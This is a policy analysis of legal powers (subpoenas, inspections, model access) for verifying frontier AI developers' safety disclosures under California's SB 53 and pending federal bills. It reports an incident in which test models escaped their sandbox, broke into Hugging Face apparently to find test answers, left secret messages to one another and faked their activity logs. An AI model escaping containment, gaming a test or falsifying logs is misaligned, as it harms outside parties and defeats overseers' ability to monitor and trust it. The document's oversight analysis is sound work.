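# Inspection, subpoena and model-access powers for verifying frontier AI disclosures

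## What frontier AI developers disclose and what it would take to check it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest of them to publish how they assess and reduce the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe. Under bills in Congress, a federal office would receive the same kind of documents. That office, the disclosure administrator, would have to find out whether the documents are true. Most of the evidence is inside the companies, in server logs, test records and the memories of staff. The legal means of obtaining this evidence are subpoenas, interviews, inspections and access to the models.

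Training a model means running an enormous number of calculations to adjust its weights. These are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone who copies them has the model. Lawmakers use the number of calculations as a rough stand-in for capability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A general-purpose model above that threshold is a frontier model, and a company that has trained one, or has started to, is a frontier developer. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, uses the same threshold for models but classifies companies by AI spending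 as well as revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

### Frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports

A frontier AI framework is a developer's written rules for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including which capabilities count as dangerous, which safeguards apply once a model has them, how the developer protects the model's weights, and how it uses its own models.

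OpenAI published such a document in May 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company committed to placing every new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards. The law leaves nearly all of this content to the company. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog.

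A transparency report covers one model, and the developer publishes it on or before release, often inside a longer technical document called a system card. A large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outsiders took part. The test records behind those summaries stay in the company. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rated the model "critical" for hacking ability in its published evaluations, the top level in an older internal policy, but gave none of the tiers from the May framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, Forlini reported.

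Incident reports go to the government, not the public. A frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027, so the best-known incident disclosure of 2026 is one that OpenAI made voluntarily.

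KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an incident during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure their ability accurately and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only way out was a service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing.

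California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the hack to them. It "did not meet the threshold", an official of the state's emergency office testified on August 10, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Whether the hack met that last condition is arguable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI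 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### The bargain over state law

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and more states may follow. Under the bargain on offer in Washington, federal law would displace state rules on frontier AI, which is called preemption, and set one disclosure standard for the country. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Its sponsors presented this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States would certainly lose authority, but the information they received in return would be useful only if it were accurate. A false report may be worse than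 none, since it gives officials and the public a reason to stop looking, and under preemption no state could demand a better one.

The politics have changed since July. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organizations opposed any deal that would "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious frontier AI bills in Congress as of December 4, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and none of them would displace stronger state laws. But the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 call for preemption, so such a deal may well return.

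California has already had some experience of receiving disclosures that it cannot easily check. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Legislators have found it easier to require disclosure than verification. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared nine American and international frameworks and found that all of them call for a published safety framework and a risk assessment. Lawmakers added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage. New York's legislators also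 dropped theirs, while Illinois kept one.

### Four powers for getting evidence

Compulsory process is any legal demand for evidence that a company cannot refuse without facing a court or a penalty. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on companies' permission instead. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate within limits it set. It restricted them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem, Mission Local reported. They still found a good deal, including the faked logs.

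Demanding documents is usually the easiest power to use. The standard tool is an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues without a judge and a court enforces if the recipient refuses. State attorneys general have similar tools and are using them on OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. According to Gizmodo, it demanded all documents on the hack and on the testing behind it, details of every employee involved in training the model, and the names of anyone who had raised concerns beforehand. California's attorney general also served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

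Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as why a team chose one test over another, or who objected and got no answer. They work best after the documents have arrived. With the names Alabama requested, for example, an investigator would know whom to question.

In an inspection, officials enter a company's premises or systems to observe, copy records and question staff. Under a subpoena, the company's own lawyers search the files and decide which ones fit the request. An inspector can look at the system where the files are kept and notice material that nobody thought to request. An AI developer's operations are largely digital, so an inspector with access to the offices but no login would learn very little.

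Model access is an outsider's ability to run a model or study its internals. The most limited form is typing in questions, as any customer can. A tester with more access can switch off the safety filters or try an unreleased version, and one with the fullest access can examine the weights. According to CSIS, by June 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, had agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Either side can end an agreement of this kind.

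Testing authority would replace the agreement with a legal right for the government to run its own tests on a model, whether or not the developer consented. This right is separate from the power to block a model's release. An agency that could only test might discover that a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, and show that the developer's report was false, yet have no power to delay the release. If it could only block releases, it would have to base its decision on what the developer or a third party had told it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model but would leave the assessment to independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies licensed by the government. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would give the government both rights. The right to test is the one that matters for finding out whether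 a disclosure is true, while blocking a release is one of several ways a government might respond to what it finds.

### The five claims

Suppose that an invented developer makes these statements about a new model and about the quarter just ended:

1. It trained the model with less computing power than the legal threshold.
2. The model scored below the danger line on a biological-weapons test.
3. The model's safeguards let through 2% of harmful test requests.
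4. The company followed its framework, including a review before staff began using the model internally.
5. No critical safety incident occurred in the quarter.

Claim 1 concerns inputs and can be checked by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each one actually performs per second and by the number of seconds they ran. Twenty thousand chips, each doing a useful 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 145 days to reach 10^26. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training on a finished model. A first run of 9 × 10^25 operations is under the line, but a further 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning takes the total over it, so a developer that quoted only the first figure would mislead even though the figure was accurate.

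If this claim is true and the company has no other model above the line, the company is not a frontier developer and did not have to make the other four statements. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would not apply to those statements either, since it covers only frontier developers. The legislature seems to have recognized this difficulty, because it told the state's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under these definitions when recommending changes to them.

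Claim 2 is a test result that compares a score with a threshold, and either can be flawed independently of the other. The developer sets the threshold in its own framework. The score depends on which version of the model the testers used, how hard they tried and whether the safety filters were on. OpenAI switched the filters off for its hacking test because refusals reveal little about what the model can do. A developer that left them on could accurately report a low score that understates the model's abilities.

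Claim 3 gives a safeguard's performance as a rate, which means little without details of the test set. If 20 of 1,000 requests got through, the true rate for requests of that kind is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%. If 1 of 50 got through, the developer can still write "2%", but the true rate could be as high as about 10%. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. Someone who tries 100 times, with an independent 2% chance each time, has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. Any filter looks good when tested on crude requests, so the wording of the requests matters as much as their number.

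Claim 4 is about whether certain people did certain things in a certain order. A real dispute about process arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a model with high cybersecurity risk without the special safeguards its framework called for (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders could compare the framework with the published report and spot a gap, but the company held the records that would settle the matter. For the invented developer, the decisive evidence may be two timestamps, one on the review and one on the first internal login.

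Claim 5 is that an event did not happen, and its truth depends heavily on how the event is defined. On the state's reading of SB 53, a developer that had the Hugging Face breakout in its quarter could still have truthfully written "no critical safety incident". The definition in the July FRONTIER Act, as Rep. Trahan's office summarizes it, includes loss of control even if no one is hurt, so under that definition the same statement would probably have been false.

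For each claim, some evidence would go a long way toward settling the matter, and a particular power reaches it:

| Claim | Type | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it | Power that obtains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computing power below the threshold | Fact about inputs | Chip-use logs and cloud bills covering every stage of training, with a total under 10^26 | Further training runs missing from the total; bills too large for the stated figure | Documents; inspection, to compare the logs with the machines |
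| 2. Below the danger line on a biological-weapons test | Test result | Full test records for the released version; a similar score when outsiders repeat the test | A higher score with filters off or with more effort; an earlier, higher score left out of the report | Model access; documents |
| 3. Safeguards let through 2% | Safeguard performance | The request set and how graders marked the answers; a similar rate on fresh requests | A much higher rate on requests that the developer has not seen | Model access; documents |
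| 4. Followed its framework, with a review before internal use | Process | A dated review that precedes the first internal login; reviewers who remember doing it | Logins before the review; a reviewer who says that the decision came first | Documents; interviews |
| 5. No critical safety incident | Absence of an event | Complete monitoring logs with no sign of one; staff who know of none | One log, message or witness describing an incident | Inspection; interviews; documents |

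Running the model helps check claims 2 and 3, because they are about how the model behaves. It does little to check the other three, which concern what the company did or what happened on its systems. For example, even thorough testing of the model would not show whether a review took place in March.

The evidence in the "confirm" column is weaker than it looks because much of it comes from the developer, and even an honest developer's records can be wrong, as the faked logs at OpenAI showed. A refutation is usually firmer, since a single authentic record can be enough to disprove a disclosure.

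### Why omissions are harder to find than false statements

An omission is harder to detect than a false statement because there is no claim to check against the records. If the developer reports a score on a biological-weapons test, the administrator can ask for the file on that test and compare the two. To find an omission, the administrator has to know or guess what the developer could have reported, and then search for it. Suppose a developer ran 10,000 tests in a quarter and the model got out of its sandbox in three of them. An inspector who reads 200 logs chosen at random has about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the three.

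The incidents that became public in 2026 often had a victim outside the developer. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems itself. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. An escape that harms no outsider leaves traces only on the developer's own systems. A developer's silence could therefore mean that nothing happened, that nobody looked, or that somebody found an incident and did not disclose it, and outsiders cannot tell which. KQED noted that developers that had announced no containment failures by July could still have had some. Meta, one of those developers, disclosed a breakout within weeks.

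The developer may not know about an incident either. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. A sincere report of no incidents from a company with poor monitoring is very weak evidence that none occurred, so an administrator checking claim 5 has to examine how the company looks for incidents as well as what it found.

Omissions are also harder to punish. SB 53 forbids "materially false or misleading" statements, except those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An omission breaks the law only if it makes another statement misleading or if the developer had a duty to disclose, and the duty to report incidents covers only events that meet the definition of an incident. General law may fill part of the gap, although a deception claim normally starts with something the company said. California's attorney general sued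 OpenAI in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

Outsiders can detect an omission when a public list shows what should have been included. The Midas Project noticed the missing risk tiers in OpenAI's reports without a subpoena because OpenAI had published the four categories in May and anyone could look for them in September. No such list exists for tests that a developer ran but left out of its report, or for incidents it classed as minor.

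## What powers current law and pending bills give the administrator

No federal statute yet requires frontier developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk, so the disclosure administrator exists only in bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, deserves the closest reading because its 74 pages set out in detail the whole bargain of federal disclosure in exchange for state authority. Rep. Jay Obernolte and five cosponsors introduced it on July 23.

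### Documents under the July FRONTIER Act

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules, receive the reports and license the private verifiers (IVOs). How much this official could see would depend on the developer's size. Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, would also have to publish a framework, hire an outside auditor every year and regularly send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to retain an IVO. A company with $30 billion in AI spending but only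 $4 billion in revenue would therefore count as "large" and would not need one.

For very large developers, section 5(n) comes closest to a power to demand documents. The developer and its IVO must give the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General the unredacted assessment report and its supporting materials on request. For example, the Under Secretary could check claim 4, that a review came before internal use, by comparing the timestamps on the review and the login records if the IVO had copied both. If the IVO never asked for the login records, they are probably not "supporting materials", and no other clause covers them.

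The bill also sets no fine for refusing a request under subsection (n). The penalty clause for section 5 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, but only for the subsections it lists by letter. It omits (n), as well as the duty in (l) to keep supporting materials for five years. This may be a lettering mistake, because the list includes (k), which only lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and puts no duty on developers. Under the current text, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, but a developer that refused a request would face no consequence until the court ruled.

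Under section 5(h), the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, whether to reproduce an IVO's findings, to check if the developer had made recommended corrections, or to follow up on a significant change in risk, such as after a critical safety incident. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face would probably justify such an order. The IVO, rather than the Under Secretary, would do the work, using its own right to see records, staff and systems. Because an assessment concerns whether the developer's risk management is adequate, it might not reveal that a developer with adequate safeguards had published a flattering test score.

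None of this would start soon, because the duty to retain an IVO begins up to a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity for the work, and the licensing rules may take 180 days before that.

The Under Secretary could also obtain documents by regulation, because the power to add to the required contents of an incident report could be used to make developers attach the relevant logs. But such a rule takes months of public notice and comment and applies to every developer, so it is a poor way to ask one company about one suspicious result. Large developers would have to name a contact person "responsible for receiving inquiries under this Act", but no clause obliges that person to answer them.

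### Redacted and unredacted audit reports

Two clauses of section 4 conflict over what the government gets from the annual compliance audit, the check most likely to catch a developer departing from its own framework. Under section 4(c)(5), a large developer must show the auditor's report to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General on request. The bill allows redactions to the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". That last ground could cover much of the report, since the audit is about risk prevention.

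Section 4(f)(2)(C), however, requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under section 4 to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. This includes the audit report, which the developer must publish.

A developer's lawyers would argue that the specific clause on audit reports overrides the general one on redactions, under a common rule for reading statutes. They could add that the drafters wrote "unredacted" in section 5(n), for IVO reports, but chose a different word here. The government's lawyers would reply that both clauses can apply, because the Attorney General would get the redacted report on request and the Under Secretary would get the full copy automatically. But 4(c)(5) also names the Under Secretary, who would have no reason to request a redacted report if they already held the full one.

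A court could rule either way, and until it did, the administrator might have only a report with its key passages redacted. Deleting "redacted consistent with subsection (f) of section 4" from section 4(c)(5) would fix most of the problem.

### The ban on "knowingly" false statements

Section 4(e) forbids a developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" in a transparency report, or to convey a false impression, about any subject the report must cover. It exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption seems to add little, because a company that publishes something it knows to be inaccurate is seldom acting in good faith. It might protect a deliberate simplification, such as rounding 2.3% to 2%, or vague wording about a weapons test.

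The word "knowingly" matters more. SB 53 has a similar exemption without that word, so a careless falsehood can violate California law. Suppose the invented developer's staff measured the 2% in claim 3 using the wrong version of the filter, and nobody checked before publication. If the failure to check was unreasonable, the statement could violate SB 53. Under the July bill, it would be lawful unless someone at the company knew it was false. The government would have to prove what people knew, and the best evidence of that is internal messages and testimony, which the Under Secretary could not demand. The Attorney General could obtain both after filing a lawsuit, but would need facts to file one.

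The ban also applies only to transparency reports. It does not cover false statements in frameworks, incident reports or summaries of internal risks, although the general federal crime of lying to the government would cover some of those. The ban covers claims 2 and 3, and it covers claim 4 if the transparency report describes the review. It does not cover claims 1 and 5, because a transparency report need not mention computing power or incidents.

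The bill is stricter about registration forms. A large developer that submits false information about its name, addresses, owners or contacts owes $10,000 a day, and the government does not have to prove that the developer knew the information was false.

### Interviews, entry and model access

The July text gives officials no subpoena power and no right to question a developer's staff, though auditors and IVOs may speak to them. An employee could report an incident through the confidential channel open to the public, but nothing in the bill would stop the employer from retaliating. The June discussion draft did include whistleblower protections, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

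Officials would have no right of entry either, even though the registration form would give the Under Secretary the address of every US office of a large developer.

The bill grants no access to models, even in section 8, which lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals, and a violation of either can bring a penalty of $10 million a day. A final order requires a formal finding. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such a risk, officials must apply them and write a technical assessment before making that finding. The bill does not say how they would get access to the model. They could open a customer account for a product on sale, but for a model still under test they would depend on the developer's cooperation or an outsider's report. An IVO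 that finds an imminent risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but smaller developers have no IVO.

The lack of access also weakens the power to block. A developer could apply for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for a provisional order, and a court could strike down a final order as arbitrary. A Secretary who had seen only the developer's own reports might hesitate to issue an order. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it, so the Secretary might be able to get access by making a government test of the model one of them. But this would not help with routine checks, because an order requires at least a preliminary determination that catastrophe is imminent.

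### What section 9 would take from the states

Section 9, the preemption clause, bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The auditing ban expressly covers any requirement to give access to a model, its weights, its training data, its source code or its evaluation results for an outside assessment. A state therefore could not require the evidence that would best test claims 2 and 3. The federal office replacing the state could not require it directly either, and would see only what a private verifier had collected from a very large developer.

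Rep. Trahan's office named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. The word "new" makes the clause's scope less clear, because a state could argue that obligations already in its law are not new. The sponsors clearly meant the clause to cover existing obligations, but courts give more weight to a statute's text than to a summary of it.

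The ban on state incident-reporting rules is broader than the federal duty that would replace them. Section 9 defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum size, and the ban covers reports of any safety or security incident involving a model. The federal duty applies only to frontier models, so a developer that lost control of a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would not have to report it to the federal government, and no state could require a report through a law aimed at AI developers.

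States would keep their generally applicable laws, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the Alabama and California subpoenas could probably go ahead. A developer might still argue that Section 9 forbids a subpoena for test records, because the section covers state orders as well as laws, and one of its three areas is the disclosure of test results "to any State". The exception for general laws looks like a good answer to that argument, but a court would have to accept it.

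In return, a state attorney general who opted in would receive incident and assessment reports and could sue for the bill's penalties. A federal suit over the same violations would pause the state's suit. Opting in would not give the attorney general the right to demand evidence before suing.

CAISI, the government's own evaluator, had an appropriation of about $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), and licensed firms may be able to hire experts whom the government cannot afford. That is a good reason to have private verifiers check disclosures, but officials should still have the legal right to do their own checks when a verifier's report seems wrong, particularly if the same bill stops every state from doing so.

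### What California, New York and Illinois can demand

All three states have enacted laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

Besides incident reports, California's SB 53 entitles the state's emergency office to regular summaries of large developers' assessments of risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law contains no subpoena power, so the attorney general had to issue September's investigative subpoena under the office's general powers. SB 53 is weaker than the federal bill on redactions. A California developer must explain each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years, but need not send it to anyone.

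New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 requires an outside evaluation, which should produce at least one account of a developer's practices that the developer did not write.

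These are mostly powers to receive documents. Preemption would end California's stricter rule on false statements and the Illinois evaluation, but the greater loss would be the states' ability to respond to later problems. A legislature that learned in 2027 that developers were misreporting their tests could not require access to the models.

### The other federal bills

H.R. 9925 grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft of June 2026. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the July bill as the draft's "frontier-oversight core". According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and risk reports, and would have CAISI certify the IVOs that audit them. It would also authorize $100 million a year for CAISI. The Future of Privacy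 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's federal testing program would be voluntary, so a developer that wanted to hide something could decline to take part.

The June draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Rep. Trahan's office expected the draft to displace a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks, Roll Call reported. The July bill's preemption is narrower, covering only three areas of catastrophic risk, but has no end date. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged it net-negative because it displaced too much state law.

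Rep. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place and keep a power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. It still relies on IVOs for evaluation and sets no binding federal safety standards. Rep. Obernolte has not formally joined the bill, though Rep. Trahan says they are still talking. The change on state law may matter more for verification than any federal provision the revision adds, because a state that distrusted the IVOs could create its own right to test models.

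Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which his office announced on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. A company that stalls on an application delays its own product, so it has more reason to provide evidence than it would under a subpoena, which the regulator has to go to court to enforce. This leverage is greatest before release and probably shrinks once the product is earning money. The approval requirement may also miss models that a developer uses only internally. IVOs would again provide the tests.

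The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline on November 19, and the sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release, and would require models to meet government standards. Officials could then check claims 2 and 3 for themselves. The evaluators would also be near the records and people behind claims 4 and 5, but being on site would not in itself give them a right to inspect the files. Rep. Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

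Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. This timing is a weakness because the government could stop a model during that period without having evaluators in place to judge whether it should be stopped.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, also relies on government testing. Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025, and Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that they were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. Under the 2025 text, the Energy Department would run standardized and in some cases classified evaluations and simulated attacks. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model, and violations would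 cost at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. The developer would also have to hand over materials the program needed, which could include code, training data and weights, so this bill gives the government a clearer right to the model itself than the others do.

A narrower House proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how much of the research behind new AI systems is done by their predecessors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This could give the government better information about industry trends, but it is not designed to check a particular company's disclosures.

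The table compares the main bills. A dash means the accounts quoted above do not mention that power, though the bill's full text may include it.

| Bill | Documents | Interviews | Entry | Model access | Power to block | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Published reports, audited by IVOs | – | – | Voluntary federal testing | – | Displaces laws on model development for three years |
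| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Required reports; IVO reports and supporting materials on request, from very large developers only | None | None | None | Emergency orders | Displaces rules in three areas, with no end date |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (November 2026) | IVO evaluations | – | – | Through IVOs | Yes | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December 2026) | Safety frameworks and incident reports | – | Government evaluators inside companies | Government tests before internal use and release | Yes | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
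| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | IVO evaluations | – | – | Through IVOs | Approval needed before release | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 (2025) | Materials needed for testing, on request | – | – | Energy Department tests | No deployment without compliance | No preemption clause |

Only the first two would displace state law on frontier AI safety, and neither lets the government test a model without the developer's consent. The bills with stronger federal testing would leave state law in place, so states would lose authority only under the bills with the weakest federal checks.

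### A threshold that only the developer can measure

Every duty in the July bill depends on whether a model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had used fewer operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so an official who relied on outside estimates could easily have assumed the law covered models it did not.

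A single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but the company must file transparency and incident reports only for models above the threshold, and emergency orders can cover only those models. Anthropic could be a very large frontier developer with an IVO on retainer and still release a leading model below the threshold without having to file a transparency report on it. If that model escaped Anthropic's control, the company would not have to tell the Under Secretary, and the Commerce Secretary could not suspend the model under section 8.

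The bill also doesn't require developers to report training compute, either in transparency reports or on the registration form, which covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer that puts its total at 9 × 10^25 files nothing for the model. To challenge that figure, the Under Secretary would need training logs or cloud bills, but the only documents the bill makes available on request come from companies that have already accepted that it covers them. The office therefore has no means of checking claim 1, on which the other four depend.

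Some of the uncertainty comes from the counting rule. Like SB 53, the U.S. House text counts later rounds of training on the same model. It does not mention the computing used for a different model whose outputs served as training material. A developer could train a very capable model with 2 × 10^26 operations, use its outputs to train a smaller one with 4 × 10^25, and sell only the smaller one. The drafters were aware of this technique, because an emergency order under section 8 extends to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, but they did not account for it in the definition.

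Section 3(f) also lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold by regulation but never lower it, even though it requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing, which is usually a reason to lower a threshold. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations one year would take about 7 × 10^25 the next. The law would no longer cover it, though it would be no safer, and Congress would have to pass another statute to cover it again.

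A better-drafted bill could separate the duty to keep and show computing records from the other duties. It might let the office demand training logs from any company that trains a model with more than, say, 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current threshold, and matching invoices from cloud providers. Companies that turned out to be below 10^26 would have no further duties. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill moves in this direction. The text on Congress.wiki calls for a plan that would include proposals for automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware, which could produce a figure that does not come from the developer. Even accurate records would still leave some of the most capable models below the threshold, though, as Kaplan's figures show. To cover those models, Congress would need a lower threshold or a test of what a model can do, and such a test would require access to the model.

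## Demanding documents and questioning staff

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the disclosure administrator could read what developers submitted and, for the largest few, what their private verifiers had collected. It could not obtain the rest of a company's files. Most regulators get such files with an administrative subpoena. A 2002 Justice Department report counted about 335 separate grants of this power by Congress.

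### How an administrative subpoena works

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so it needs a statute to issue a subpoena. The statute sets out who may issue one, for what kinds of investigation, and usually which court will enforce it.

An official then signs the subpoena, which describes the records and sets a date for handing them over, and serves it on the company. The company's lawyers nearly always call before that date to ask for more time and propose narrower wording, and most disputes end in a deal. If talks fail, the company can object formally, and at some agencies it can petition the agency to withdraw or narrow the demand. The company usually cannot sue to block the subpoena in advance, because the Supreme Court held in *Reisman v. Caplin* (1964) that people can raise their objections to a tax summons when the government tries to enforce it.

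If the company still refuses, the agency has to ask a federal district court to enforce the demand, because it cannot itself fine or jail anyone for refusing. The agency files a petition with a sworn statement from an investigator, the judge orders the company to explain why it should not have to comply, and the two sides argue mostly in writing. If the agency wins, the judge orders the company to produce the records. A company that disobeys that order is in contempt of court and can be fined daily until it complies.

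A company that refuses a subpoena usually pays only legal fees until a judge rules. Enforcing a contested subpoena can take months, and an appeal can take longer. By then, the company may have released the model and replaced it with another. Congress could set a deadline for the court to rule. It could also let daily penalties run from the original due date if the judge finds the company had no reasonable ground for refusing.

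### The tests courts apply

In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the Labor Department wanted records from newspaper publishers to see whether they were obeying the federal wage law. The publishers argued that the department first had to show that the law covered them. The Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate whether a company is covered, and that it does not need probable cause to believe that someone broke the law. It is enough that Congress authorized the investigation, the records are relevant, and the demand is not too vague or too broad.

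This ruling would help verify claim 1, the invented developer's statement that it trained its model below the legal threshold. The developer could not withhold its training logs by denying that it was a frontier developer. But the statute would have to allow subpoenas to "any person", because a power limited to frontier developers would let the developer make the same argument again.

In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier ruling. The Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, "or even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. An administrator with subpoena power could therefore check a few disclosures each year at random.

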